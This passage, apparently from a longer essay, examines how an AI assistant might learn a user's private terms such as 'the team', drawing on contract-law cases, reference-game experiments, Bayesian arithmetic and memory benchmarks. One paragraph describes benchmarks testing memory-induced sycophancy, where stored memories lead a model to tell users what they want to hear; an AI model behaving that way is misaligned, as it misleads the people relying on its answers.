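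Another of the drafters' comments makes it harder to infer a meaning from conduct. A party may let something pass without agreeing that the contract allows it. Lawyers call this a waiver, because the party gives up a right on that occasion while the term keeps its meaning. When it is difficult to tell whether an act waives a term or shows what the term means, the drafters prefer waiver whenever that is needed to keep commercial contracts flexible and to prevent surprise or hardship.

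Users often waive small departures from their instructions. Suppose "the team" means Ana, Ben and Chloe, but Chloe is on holiday, so the assistant sends a file only to Ana and Ben. The user sees the two names and says nothing, because Chloe can catch up next week. If the assistant concludes that "the team" now means Ana and Ben, it has mistaken her tolerance for a definition, and Chloe will miss the next file too. A user who knew that her assistant drew such conclusions would have to object to every small departure, even ones she didn't mind.

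### Two price rises in Hawaii

Two occasions were enough in *Nanakuli Paving and Rock Company v. Shell Oil Company* (1981), a Ninth Circuit appeal over the price of asphalt. Nanakuli, Hawaii's second-largest asphalt paving contractor, bought all its asphalt from Shell. Their 1969 contract set the price at "Shell's Posted Price at time of delivery". On 4 January 1974 Nanakuli received a letter raising the price from $44 to $76 a ton, effective 1 January. It had already used the old price in bids that needed 7,200 tons, and government agencies would not let paving companies pass on later increases. Nanakuli asked Shell for price protection, meaning the old price for work already bid, but Shell refused. A jury awarded Nanakuli $220,800, the trial judge set the verdict aside, and the appeals court restored it.

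Shell had raised its price only twice before under this contract. In 1970 it announced an increase from $35 to $40, effective 1 September, but when Nanakuli protested, Shell held the old price for four months. The price was due to rise again to $44 at the start of 1971, but Shell held it at $40 for another three months. Shell argued that it had merely waived the higher price on those occasions, and it relied on both of the drafters' comments.

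The judges replied that the comment rules out one occasion without saying how many are needed. Only these two occasions before 1974 called for price protection, and Shell had given it both times. They added that the drafters' preference for waiver applies only to ambiguous conduct, and the jury was entitled to decide whether Shell's was ambiguous. One piece of evidence was a 1970 memo from Blee, a Shell manager who had negotiated the contract. He suggested that if Shell's agent in Hawaii could not persuade Nanakuli to accept the new price in September, he might "bargain" to keep the old one until the end of the year. The court took this as a sign that Blee thought Nanakuli had a right to some protection. That seems a lot to infer from one word, since a supplier might also bargain with a good customer over a favour.

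The number of opportunities matters as well as the number of matching acts. Two matches in two opportunities are a consistent practice, while two in twenty would look like an exception. If a user has asked her assistant forty times to send a file to "the team" and only eleven of those files went to the three designers, the eleven are much weaker evidence that "the team" means the designers than they would be if she had made no other requests.

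A good deal of other evidence pointed the same way as Shell's two concessions. Suppliers of crushed rock on the island routinely protected pavers against price rises, as did Chevron, the only other asphalt supplier in Hawaii. Shell's agent visited Nanakuli's offices at least weekly and often knew about its bids. Shell gave price protection again at its next two increases, though under different contracts. In a separate opinion, Judge Kennedy wrote that the evidence of custom was necessary to the result. The case is therefore weak authority for the idea that any two matching acts fix a meaning. Similarly, sending to the three designers twice is better evidence of what "the team" means if people in design studios also use the phrase for whoever is on the current project.

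The Shell managers who refused in 1974 did not know about the earlier concessions. They searched for written proof, but one of them could find nothing from before 1972 because Shell had reorganised its departments. They did not ask the agent in Hawaii, who had been there throughout. An assistant that can search only part of its history may also undercount earlier uses, and the user is usually the one who can correct it.

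### How quickly people settle on a name

Psychologists study how private names develop with repeated reference games, in which partners name the same unfamiliar items for each other over many rounds. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, ran one with eight pairs of Stanford students. A screen separated the students in each pair, and both had the same twelve cards, each showing a tangram, an abstract figure made from seven simple shapes. One student, the director, had the cards in a fixed order and described them one by one. The other, the matcher, had to put a shuffled set in the same order, and both could talk as much as they liked. The experimenters then told them about any mismatches, rearranged the cards and started another round. Each pair played six rounds in about 25 minutes, and the pairs misplaced only 2 per cent of the cards.

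One director first described a figure as someone ice skating with two arms stuck out in front. In the second round the director called it "the person ice skating that has two arms", and from the fourth round on, "the ice skater". On average, directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, while the number of times they spoke about each figure fell from 3.7 to about one. Most of the decrease came between the first and second rounds.

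Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also counted how often the director named a figure and the matcher placed it without further discussion. This happened for 18 per cent of placements in the first round, 55 per cent in the second, 75 per cent in the third and 84 per cent in the sixth. After one earlier round, then, partners still needed to discuss nearly half of the figures. The hardest figure needed an average of 26.5 words a round and the easiest 9.7, so no single number of uses settles every name.

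When the matcher said "okay" and the pair moved on, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs counted this as acceptance but not as proof of understanding. The check at the end of each round exposed any mistakes within minutes. The user's silence about her eleven files may never be checked this way. If she doesn't read the names and nobody complains about a missing file, a wrong reading can last for months.

Repetition does little to establish a private meaning without feedback. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) discusses a study in which people repeatedly described the same items for an imagined reader who would see the descriptions later. The descriptions did not get shorter, and some got longer. In other studies, the listener could not speak, and the speaker learned only whether the listener had chosen correctly. Speakers still shortened their descriptions when the listener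 succeeded, but kept them long when the listener went on making mistakes.

Once people have a name for something, they tend to keep it. In a 1996 experiment by Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark, which Hawkins and colleagues summarise, people called an item "the shoe" when it was the only shoe in the set. When the experimenters put it among other shoes, speakers switched to a more exact name such as "the pennyloafer". When the original set came back, many speakers kept saying "the pennyloafer", even though "the shoe" would have been enough.

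An assistant could easily misread a name that a user keeps after the original reason for it is gone. Suppose a user starts writing "the design team" while she is also working with a sales team, and keeps writing it after the sales project ends. She no longer needs the word "design" to tell two teams apart, so the assistant should not infer from it that she still has a second team in mind.

The user's promotion made "the team" ambiguous, just as the extra shoes made "the shoe" ambiguous. Speakers in the experiment switched away from "the shoe", so if she still meant only the three designers, she might have been expected to write "the designers". Her keeping the old phrase is some evidence that she means all nine, but only if she noticed the ambiguity. The speakers could see the other shoes, whereas a manager typing between meetings may not be thinking about her six new colleagues.

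### What happens with a new partner

*When conceptual pacts are broken* gives two possible reasons why people keep using the same name for an object. They may associate the name with the object because they have heard it before, or they may have formed a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement with a particular partner to view the object in a certain way. If the name depends on a pact, a speaker has no reason to expect a stranger to know it.

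Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) replaced the listener after six rounds. According to Hawkins and colleagues, speakers went back to longer descriptions with the new partner and then shortened them again. Listeners rarely misunderstood at any stage. The speakers had therefore kept track of who would understand a short name, as well as getting used to it themselves.

Yet people don't start from nothing with each new acquaintance. Hawkins and colleagues explain this with a hierarchical Bayesian model, in which a person holds beliefs about meaning at two levels and revises both as evidence comes in. The upper level covers how people in a community generally use words, and the lower level covers how one particular partner uses them. The general beliefs serve as the starting assumption, or prior, for each new partner. In symbols, the model is

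P(φₖ, Θ | Dₖ) ∝ P(Dₖ | φₖ) × P(φₖ | Θ) × P(Θ).

Here Θ is the community's usage, φₖ is the set of meanings that partner *k* uses, and Dₖ is the conversation with that partner so far. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". On the right, P(Θ) is how plausible that usage was to begin with, P(φₖ | Θ) is how likely someone from such a community is to use those meanings, and P(Dₖ | φₖ) is how likely the conversation would be if the partner did use them. For example, Θ might favour nine people for "the team", while a department head's past requests gradually move φₖ towards three.

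The model also explains why descriptions start long. Suppose a speaker thinks that each of two words has a 55 per cent chance of pointing the listener to the right object. If she uses one word, it will mislead him 45 per cent of the time. If she uses both, they will mislead him only when he misunderstands both, which happens about 20 per cent of the time (0.45 × 0.45). When he misunderstands only one, the two words contradict each other, so he learns nothing but forms no false belief. The second word is therefore worth the effort at first. After a few successes, she is confident enough in one word to drop the other. A user who first wrote "the team (Ana, Ben and Chloe)" and later dropped the names would be doing much the same.

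The hierarchical model predicts that speakers will lengthen their descriptions for each new partner, but by less each time, as they find that one partner after another understands the same names. Under a simpler model in which people keep a single vocabulary for everybody, speakers would go on using short names with a new partner, while under one in which they keep a completely separate vocabulary for each partner, every new partnership would begin with equally long descriptions.

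Hawkins and colleagues tested these predictions on 92 people in 23 groups of four. Each person played four rounds with each of the other three, describing four tangrams by chat. Speakers shortened their descriptions with every partner and lengthened them when the partner changed, but their first descriptions for each new partner got shorter. Only the hierarchical model predicted all three results.

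An assistant can infer little about one user's private meanings from another's. But if many department heads use "the team" for the people on a current project, the assistant should change its starting assumption about the next department head. In this way, course of dealing can grow into something like usage of trade. Private names are probably harder to establish in an office than in the experiment, where nobody arrives with a usual name for an abstract drawing. "The team" already has an ordinary meaning, so it should take more evidence to replace it.

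### How much each use adds

A different user has headed a department of nine all along. She writes "send this to the team", and the assistant cautiously sends the file only to the three designers who worked on it, then shows her their names. The probability that she meant only those three is, say, 0.2, since most department heads would mean everyone. If she did mean only them, the probability that she doesn't object is 0.95, since she might occasionally want to add someone. If she didn't, it is 0.30, because she may be busy or may not mind the other six seeing the file later. These figures are only illustrative.

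If she doesn't object, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that "the team" means the three designers:

(0.2 × 0.95) ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.30) = 0.19 ÷ 0.43 = 0.44.

A second silence raises the probability to 0.71 and a third to 0.89. Each silence multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.30, or about 3.2. An objection has a larger effect in the other direction. If she objects to the three names on the fourth occasion, the probability falls from 0.89 to 0.36, even before the assistant considers what she says.

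On these figures, it takes two occasions to make the private meaning more likely than not, which is the usual standard of proof in an American civil case. This result fits both the drafters' comment and the asphalt case, but it depends on the starting figure. If the assistant had started at 0.25 instead of 0.2, a single silence would have raised the probability to 0.51.

The calculation also assumes that the user reads the names. If she never reads them, she won't object whether the assistant is right or wrong, so her silence is no evidence and the probability stays at 0.2. The table covers the case where she reads only some of the lists and the assistant can't tell which.

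| Silences so far | Reads every list | Reads half | Reads one in ten | Never reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 11 | over 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

A user's silence about a list of names is evidence of acceptance only if the user read the list, so two silences from a user who reads every list are stronger evidence than eleven from a user who reads a tenth of them. An assistant would therefore learn more by making one list hard to miss than by sending ten more files with the names in small print.

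Another assumption is that the occasions are independent: once the true meaning is fixed, her reaction to one list doesn't affect how she is likely to react to the next. In practice, her reactions may share a cause. If she decided in the first week that the assistant could be trusted with email, she may have skimmed every list since. In the extreme case, where the first silence guarantees the rest, eleven silences provide no more evidence than one, and the probability stays at 0.44. The true figure for a real user probably lies between 0.44 and near certainty, but the number of sends alone isn't enough to determine where.

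Older evidence also counts for less. Hawkins and colleagues give older observations less weight in their model, partly because a partner's usage may change, and several of their simulations use a discount factor of 0.8. If each silence counts for 0.8 as much as the one after it, eleven silences count as about 4.6 at full weight, and no number of them can count as more than five. With the figures above, the probability could never rise beyond about 0.99. The factor of 0.8 is a simulation setting rather than a measurement of people, but any constant discount limits how much evidence repetition can provide.

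For the user with the reorganisation plan, the eleven sends cannot show whether "the team" was a label or a description, because she was equally likely to stay silent either way. Each send multiplies the odds by one, so even a hundred sends before her promotion would not have changed them. After her promotion, a single file that she knowingly lets go to only three of the nine would be better evidence than all eleven earlier sends.

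### How far a settled meaning extends

Even a meaning that is certain for one kind of request may not apply to another. Suppose the department head has sent "the team" dozens of design files, always meaning the three designers, and then writes "tell the team about the new holiday rules". The designers were the natural readers of the design files, but holiday rules affect everybody.

In the phosphate decision, a court let a buyer argue that the contract's tonnage was only a projection. A commentator named Kirst objected that the judges should have asked which earlier contracts the trade had treated as estimates. If those were short-term deals on standard forms, they revealed little about a detailed three-year agreement that the parties had negotiated at length. The Ninth Circuit thought this a fair test and applied it in Nanakuli. Chevron's contract with its own main paving customer was also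 a long-term supply agreement at the seller's posted price, so Chevron's practice was relevant to what Shell's contract meant.

In that case, price protection applied only when the price rose, and only to work the paver had already committed to at the old price. Those limits helped Nanakuli because the court could treat the practice as an exception to the posted price rather than a contradiction of it. Similarly, an assistant that records the conditions of a habit, such as the kind of file and the project, has a much stronger basis for following it when those conditions recur.

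People extend private names to things they have never discussed. *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (Ji, Bergey and colleagues, 2025) studied 151 pairs of participants. Each participant first typed descriptions of twenty tangrams alone. The pairs then played a reference game with ten other tangrams, of which five were the target in every round and five only once. Finally, each participant described the original twenty again. Some of these looked like shapes from the game, although the partners had never discussed them.

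After the game, partners described the undiscussed shapes in slightly more similar ways than before, with an average increase of 0.03 on a scale where identical descriptions score 1. Participants reused their wording from the game most closely for shapes that looked most like the ones they had discussed. It is less clear whether a name used in every round spread further than one used once. The estimated difference was close to zero, but another statistical test on the same data favoured a difference.

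The study suggests that a private meaning should count for less as a new request becomes less like the old ones. But an assistant has to judge which similarities matter. A system that compares texts might treat a reorganisation plan and a design brief as similar if both are ten-page documents with the same layout. To interpret "the team", the assistant should instead consider who has a reason to read the file and who should not see it. A spreadsheet of designers' pay concerns design staff, but sending it to the people who receive the design files would be a serious mistake.

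The assistant can put a figure on this doubt. Let *t* be the probability that the meaning from the design files carries over to the new kind of request. If it doesn't carry over, the assistant is back at its starting probability of 0.2. If the old meaning is practically certain for design files, the probability that "the team" means the three designers in the new request is

*t* + (1 − *t*) × 0.2.

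With *t* at 0.5, this comes to 0.6. Suppose the department head asks the assistant to send "the team" a reorganisation plan. Under the earlier assumptions, it should send the plan to the three without asking only if it is more than 80 per cent sure, so *t* has to be above 0.75. More requests to send design files cannot raise *t* that far, because they show only what she means by "the team" when she sends design files. Her answer to one question about a personnel document would tell the assistant more.

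## How well language models learn and apply private meanings

The second and third views both require an assistant to learn from earlier exchanges what a user means by a phrase, and to use that meaning only where it applies. Researchers have mostly tested language models on an easier task, the repeated reference game, which takes place in a single session.

A model in such a game can be the listener, which has to understand its partner's shorthand, or the speaker, which has to produce its own. The assistant with the reorganisation plan needs to understand shorthand far more than it needs to produce it, because its reports to the user should spell out the recipients' names.

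### What the models of 2024 could do

In *Talk Less, Interact Better*, Hua and Artzi (2024) tested five multimodal models (models that take images as well as text): GPT-4 with vision, Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision, Claude 3 Opus, and the open models IDEFICS and LLaVA. The test used 54 recorded games between people, each with four similar images and six rounds.

As speakers, none of the models shortened their descriptions without being told to. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer descriptions as the game went on and kept introducing new words, while IDEFICS and LLaVA mostly repeated their first attempt. When Hua and Artzi told the models to shorten their messages, the three stronger ones did so but kept changing the words. They settled on short, stable names only when also told to reuse earlier words and then keep the resulting name.

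The models did better as listeners, when they read messages from the recorded human speakers. These messages grew shorter each round. Without the history of the game, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 87.5 to 83.8 per cent over the rounds. With the history, it rose from 88.9 to 91.2 per cent, but the rise was not statistically significant. When the images appeared only once and kept the same labels throughout, GPT-4 and Claude reached 100 per cent, about as accurate as people.

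When labels are fixed, a model can learn that a certain phrase goes with image B without looking at image B. This shortcut is a flaw in a test of vision, but it would be good enough for an assistant, which only has to connect "the team" with three names.

### Later games with GPT-5

Newer models can settle on stable descriptions with each other, but they still struggle to do so with people. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) paired 109 people with either another person or GPT-5, without telling them which. Over 50 rounds, the partners took turns describing ten tangrams. The researchers also paired GPT-5 with a copy of itself.

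| Pair | Accuracy, first block | Accuracy, last block | Words per message, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 to 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 to 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 by the end |

People mostly described the figures by what they resembled, such as an ice skater, while GPT-5 tended to list triangles and angles. In mixed pairs, the human often proposed a short name that GPT-5 did not adopt. GPT-5 was also no more likely to reuse a description that had worked with a person than one that had failed.

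In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use comparisons and to get briefer as the game went on. Its messages became as short as a person's, and accuracy improved a little, but mixed pairs still did much worse than human pairs. The researchers suspect that people and models see different things in the figures. If so, the results may underestimate how well mixed pairs would do in office work, where knowing who is on the team doesn't depend on seeing a resemblance.

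Two copies of GPT-5 may not be forming private names at all. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents with 42 human pairs. As a control, they made artificial pairs by matching rounds from two different games in which the speakers described the same figure at about the same stage. These speakers both knew the figure but had no history with each other. If partners develop their own names, real pairs should share more wording than artificial ones.

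Among human pairs, the odds that a turn contained shared wording were nearly seven times as high in real pairs as in artificial ones. For GPT-5, about 98 per cent of turns contained shared wording in both real and artificial pairs. Its descriptions averaged 59 words or word fragments a turn, against 7 for people, and were so thorough that a stranger, Holmes's "normal speaker of English", could have followed them. GPT-5 guessed right in 95 per cent of rounds, but its failures were concentrated late in the game, when a shared history should have helped most.

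This seems to conflict with the jump from 56 to 99 per cent, which Jones and colleagues take as a sign of real conventions. They ran GPT-5 at low reasoning effort and the other group ran it at high, so the opening descriptions in the Jones study may have been worse and left more to learn.

Other results are also discouraging. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 89 pairs in every combination of person and model, and concluded that the models could not produce and interpret such names well enough for smooth communication. *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (2026) describes an earlier study in which models listened in on human pairs. The models did not consistently improve from round to round, even with the full dialogue available. A new model that reads transcripts of a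 user's exchanges with an older one is in a similar position, because it took no part in the exchanges it has to interpret.

All of this concerns pictures, and GPT-5 dates from August 2025. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may do better.

### Training models to use shorter names

In 2025 two groups tried to train the missing habit into models. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, took their examples of human conversation from 2,000 television scripts. They used a program that detects when two phrases refer to the same thing to find places where a character first mentions something at length and later more briefly. For example, a character might say "the man who fixed our boiler" in one scene and "the boiler man" in the next.

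The researchers made a pair of possible continuations from each such place for the model to compare. They used 11,106 pairs to train the model to prefer the short phrase at a later mention, and another 10,135 to train it to prefer the full phrase at a first mention. Without the second set, the model might learn to say "the boiler man" to someone who had never heard of him.

The models also learned to put a special marker before any repeated mention, so that they would treat it differently from a first one. Training then minimised the loss

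−σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₊)) + σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₋)).

Here *x* is the conversation so far, *y*₊ is the preferred continuation and *y*₋ is the rejected one. The score *r* measures how much more likely the model is to write a continuation now than before training, and σ maps that score to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred continuation becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely.

Hua and colleagues trained two small open models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, and tested them on a reference game that used names of everyday objects instead of pictures. The speaker had to describe an object, such as a dustpan, without using any part of its name. Models without this training, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not become more efficient and often became wordier. Over six rounds, the trained Gemma shortened its messages by 26 per cent, from 42.1 characters to 31.0, and the trained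 Llama by 14 per cent. People got down to 17.3 characters. That figure somewhat overstates how concise people are, because the researchers left out the 35.5 per cent of human speakers who kept changing their descriptions, some of whom thought the rules required it.

A second test used 481 cases from dialogues in which an agent answers questions from a document. GPT-4o judged that the trained Llama referred back to things more concisely than the original model in 135 cases and less concisely in 46, with 291 ties. But GPT-4o was comparing brevity, and the listener in the reference game was GPT-4o-mini, so neither test measured whether a person would understand the trained models' shorthand.

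Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, did test that. They used no recordings of human partners getting to know each other. Instead, a speaker model and a listener model, both built on Gemma 3, played hundreds of simulated games with four images each. On every turn the speaker wrote four candidate messages and the listener guessed from each. The researchers picked out the shortest message that led to a correct guess, *t*\*, and trained the speaker to prefer it to any other candidate *t* for which

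|*u*(*t*)| > |*u*(*t*\*)| or *l*(*t*) ≠ *c*(*t*).

In words, the other message was longer, or the listener's guess *l* did not match the target *c*.

The trained speaker then played with people, 65 recruited for photographs and 60 for tangrams. Each listener also played a game with a comparison model. Over a game with photographs, the trained speaker's messages became 41 per cent shorter while listeners' success rose by 15 or 16 per cent (the paper gives both figures). With tangrams, messages became 29 per cent shorter and success rose by 27 per cent. By the last round, listeners responded faster to the trained speaker than to the comparison models. They had no clear preference between the models on photographs, but on tangrams they preferred the trained speaker to the model it was built from.

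Both parts of the reward were necessary. A speaker trained only for success was more accurate, but its messages grew 7 per cent longer. When the speaker was trained only for brevity, a simulated listener's accuracy on photographs was close to chance. An assistant trained mainly to keep its replies short could likewise give replies that tell the user too little, such as "Done".

### From one conversation to the next

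In all of these games, the model's context could hold everything it needed from earlier rounds. Vaduguru and colleagues point out that longer and more complex interactions may not fit. To apply a meaning from an earlier session, an assistant has to rely on its memory system.

No published test seems to isolate how well models learn and apply a user's own terms, nicknames or shorthand. *DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, October 2026) presents the closest measure, a benchmark that covers what an assistant should remember about a user and how that particular assistant should work with her. Two assistants serving the same user may need different memories because they have different histories with her, much as a course of dealing belongs to the two parties who built it up.

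The benchmark has 61,210 questions about 50,961 generated sessions, and nine annotators reviewed the material. None of its six memory types is specifically for vocabulary, so a private meaning would probably count as a fact about the user or as a rule the assistant learned from working with her.

Tao and colleagues tested each of 20 models in two ways. In one, they gave the model the correct memories along with the question. In the other, the model had to write its own memories session by session, update them and search them. The table shows results for four of the stronger or better-known models. The last column is what remains after subtracting correct answers and refusals.

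| Model | Correct with the right memories supplied | Correct with its own memories | Declined to answer | Wrong or unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 75% | 9% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 70% | 12% | 18% |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 92% | 69% | 18% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 42% | 16% |

Models are therefore good at using a relevant memory once they have it, but much worse at recording it. Given one session at a time, GPT-5.6 Sol recorded only 13 per cent of the entries the annotators had marked as worth keeping, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, recorded 24 per cent. Even when GPT-5.6 Sol had a complete and correct memory to search, its top choices included only 56 per cent of the entries it needed.

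The benchmark counts a refusal as a failure because every question has an answer. In practice, an assistant can ask its user what a term means, so a refusal may do much less harm than a wrong answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro got far fewer questions right than GPT-5.6 Sol, but also gave slightly fewer wrong answers. A user might well prefer Gemini for a confidential plan, but not for a lunch invitation.

### Memories applied where they don't belong

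An assistant can also remember a meaning correctly and use it in the wrong place. Suppose a user who calls Ana, Ben and Chloe "the team" also plays football at weekends, and writes "book a table for the team after Saturday's match". An assistant that invites Ana, Ben and Chloe has remembered the private meaning but missed that "the team" here means the football team.

Several benchmarks from 2026 test for similar errors, though with facts and preferences rather than the meanings of words. *PersistBench* (2026) tests for two. The first is cross-domain leakage, in which a memory from one part of a user's life affects an answer about another, as in the football example. The second is memory-induced sycophancy, in which memories about the user make the model more likely to tell her what she wants to hear. In the benchmark's simplest set-up, which the paper describes as common in deployed products,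 the model receives every stored memory with every request. The model would therefore see the line about the designers when the user wrote about football, and would have to recognise for itself that the line was irrelevant.

*OP-Bench* (2026) covers assistants that personalise too much. According to *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), *OP-Bench* divides the problem into irrelevance, repetition and sycophancy. An assistant that mentioned the three designers at the start of every reply would be repetitive, even if it never sent a file to the wrong person.

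*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives models a choice close to the one between the three views. For each request, the model must decide whether to ignore a remembered preference, let it support the answer, or let it dominate. An assistant following the first view would always ignore a private meaning, and one following the second would let the meaning dominate once it was established. On the third view, the right choice depends on the request, so an assistant could follow that view only if it could tell which requests call for which choice.

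A model can easily pass a test of misapplied memory by never using memory at all. *PersonaMem-v3* avoids this by testing for both ordinary and excessive personalisation. *PairPref* (2026) describes another safeguard in HUSH-Bench, a benchmark that compares a model's behaviour with the memory, without it, and when the user openly invites the model to use it.

The same methods would work for private meanings. A researcher could give a model a history in which "the team" means three designers, then send it one request that fits that meaning and another that does not. Running both requests again without the history would show whether the model had used the history or had reached the right answer from the ordinary meaning alone.

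### Meanings that users define

A user can spare the assistant much of this inference by saying what her terms mean. The best-documented attempt to build a system on such definitions predates today's assistants. *Naturalizing a Programming Language via Interactive Learning* (Wang, Ginn and colleagues, 2017) describes Voxelurn, a program in which people typed commands to build coloured structures out of small cubes.

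Voxelurn began with a small, exact programming language. If it could not interpret a command, or the user rejected all its interpretations, it prompted her to define the command in terms it could already interpret. She could define "add brown top 3 times" as "repeat 3 [add brown top]". She could then use the new command to define a palm tree, and the palm tree to define something larger.

Seventy people passed a qualifying task, and 42 of them then built whatever they liked. They wrote 2,495 definitions over three days. Of the last 10,000 commands that users accepted, 85.9 per cent were in the language they had taught the program rather than the one it started with.

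Even with a definition, the program had to infer how far it extended. From a definition of "add red top times 3", it inferred that other colours, directions and numbers would work too. Sometimes it generalised wrongly. One user defined a tower "3 tall 9 wide", but the numbers did not match those in the steps that built it, so the program could not tell what to vary. An assistant told that "'the team' means Ana, Ben and Chloe" has the same difficulty, because it cannot tell whether a fourth designer would count.

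Two of the program's rules would suit an assistant. First, users could not redefine words in the original language. When Wang and colleagues allowed this, ambiguities spread out of control, and "red" came to mean many different colours. An assistant could decline to learn private meanings for numbers or for "not", so that a user could always override her own shorthand by saying "all nine".

The second rule required users to choose one reading of any ambiguous phrase when they put it in a definition, so that the ambiguity would not carry over into every later use of the new command. For example, "move forward" could mean moving the cubes or moving only the selection.

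In a 2016 predecessor to Voxelurn, each user had a private language. Voxelurn's users all shared one, so newcomers could use what others had taught. In a similar study with robots, *Precise but Natural Specification for Robot Tasks* (2018), participants who used invented commands mostly used ones that others had defined. A vocabulary that spreads like this is closer to a usage of trade than to a private meaning.

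Some people write few definitions, like the two participants in the robot study who solved the tasks step by step, with 183 and 112 basic commands. ChatGPT's users also seem to define little, since few of their stored memories began with an explicit request. Voxelurn's users had unusual encouragement to write definitions, because the researchers paid bonuses to those whose definitions other people used most.

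An assistant can make it easier for users to define their terms by asking when it is unsure what they mean. Li, Radensky and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Task and Concept Learning from Natural Language Instructions and GUI Demonstrations*, found that people often used vague concepts in their instructions. They then built PUMICE, a phone assistant that asked users what they meant and let them answer in words or by demonstrating in an app. Ten people tried it in a laboratory, which was enough to show that the method was usable, but not how many people would take the trouble to use it at work.

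Today's assistants could go further and draft the definition themselves. After a few messages to the same three people, an assistant might ask, "When you say 'the team', do you mean Ana, Ben and Chloe, or whoever is working for you at the time?" It can then store the user's answer as a label or a description.

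## Correcting a remembered meaning that is stale or mistaken

A remembered meaning can fail in three ways. It may be stale, meaning that it was once right and no longer is, which can happen even to a definition the user approved. It may be mistaken, meaning that the system inferred it wrongly from the start. Or it may be right but applied too widely, as when the assistant takes "the team" to mean three designers when the user is talking about a football team. Changing the entry won't fix this last problem, because the error lies in how the assistant used it.

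The line "User's team: Ana, Ben and Chloe, designers" could be either stale or mistaken. If the system stored it as a description, it was right until the user's promotion. If the system stored it as a label she never intended, it was mistaken from the first send. A stale entry was a sound basis for everything the assistant did before the change, but a mistaken one puts all its earlier uses in doubt.

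### How a wrong inference confirms itself

Suppose a different user has always run a department of nine and means all of them by "the team". In March she writes, "Ana, Ben and Chloe did well on the launch. What a team!" The system records those three as her team. A week later she asks the assistant to send some notes to "the team". It uses that record to send them to the three and replies "Done". She has no reason to check, and the other six don't complain because they don't know about the notes. The system then records that it sent notes to the team and that she did not object. The next time she uses the phrase, it finds two records supporting the wrong meaning instead of one. After eleven sessions it has many such records, and the assistant itself produced nearly all of them.

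No published study seems to measure how often this happens, but research systems already have some components that could contribute to it. In *Memory of Memory*, Qin and Lu (2026) designed a system that counts the observations supporting each remembered value, although they kept ranking by that count turned off in their experiments. If such a system counted the assistant's own unchallenged actions as support, a value's count would rise each time the assistant used it.

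Search can make this worse. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *MemMachine* that their memory system tended to return the assistant's messages ahead of the user's, because the assistant's are longer and give the search more sentences to match. Adding "user:" to the start of each query raised the system's score on a memory test from 85.5 to 87.0 per cent. Without such a correction, a search for "the team" might return eleven of the assistant's reports before the user's one remark.

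The system's confidence can drift far from the evidence. Suppose her remark in March makes it 60 per cent likely that she means the three. If the system treats each silence as if she had read the names, then on the figures used earlier it puts the chance of error after eleven sessions at about one in 480,000.

But she never saw a list, so her silences aren't evidence. The probability is still 60 per cent, and the eleven sessions provide only one observation, the remark in March.

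If she glances at some of the lists, the truth lies somewhere between. Statisticians often treat *n* observations with a correlation of ρ between each pair as worth roughly

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Eleven sessions are then worth 5.5 observations if ρ is 0.1, 1.8 if it is 0.5, and 1.1 if it is 0.9. The formula is exact only for averages, so it is a rough guide here. Still, even moderate correlation removes most of the value of repetition.

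To avoid treating its own past actions as evidence of what the user meant, a system can store what the user wrote separately from what the assistant did, and count an action as support for an inferred meaning only if the user gave some sign of having seen it. The best time to ask the user is before the assistant first uses that meaning, because every later use will seem to support it.

### How fast a meaning goes out of date

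An entry that was right when the system wrote it becomes less reliable with age. Suppose that private meanings change at a constant rate of 5 per cent a month. The chance that one still holds after *t* months is then

e^(−0.05*t*),

which is 0.74 after six months and 0.55 after twelve. On the earlier figures for the reorganisation plan, the assistant should send it to the three designers without asking only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that she means them. If she confirmed the meaning at the start of March, the chance would fall below that level in the middle of July.

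The 5 per cent is an example, and no single rate would suit every phrase. The meaning of "the current client" may last a few weeks, while a nickname for a colleague can last as long as the job. The count of months should restart when the user shows she still means the same people, for example by naming them. If it restarted whenever the assistant used the entry, every use of a mistaken meaning would make it look recently confirmed.

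Decay does not correct an entry that was wrong from the start. If *p*₀ is the probability that the entry was right at first, the probability that it is right after time *t* is *p*₀ × e^(−0.05*t*). With *p*₀ at 0.6, the entry was already too uncertain to rely on for a confidential plan when the system wrote it.

A known event should count for much more than elapsed time. Suppose that a promotion like the user's ends the old meaning of "the team" in six cases out of ten. A month after she last confirmed the meaning, the chance that it still holds is 0.95, and news of the promotion lowers this to 0.38. Without that news, the chance would take another eighteen months to fall as far. An assistant with access to the staff directory should therefore recheck its entries about her colleagues when the directory changes. A fixed expiry date would be a poor substitute, because a ninety-day limit would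 discard many meanings that were still good, yet keep a week-old one in force right after a promotion.

### How the law ends a settled practice

Contract law generally lets a party leave a settled practice for the future, while protecting what the other side did in reliance on it.

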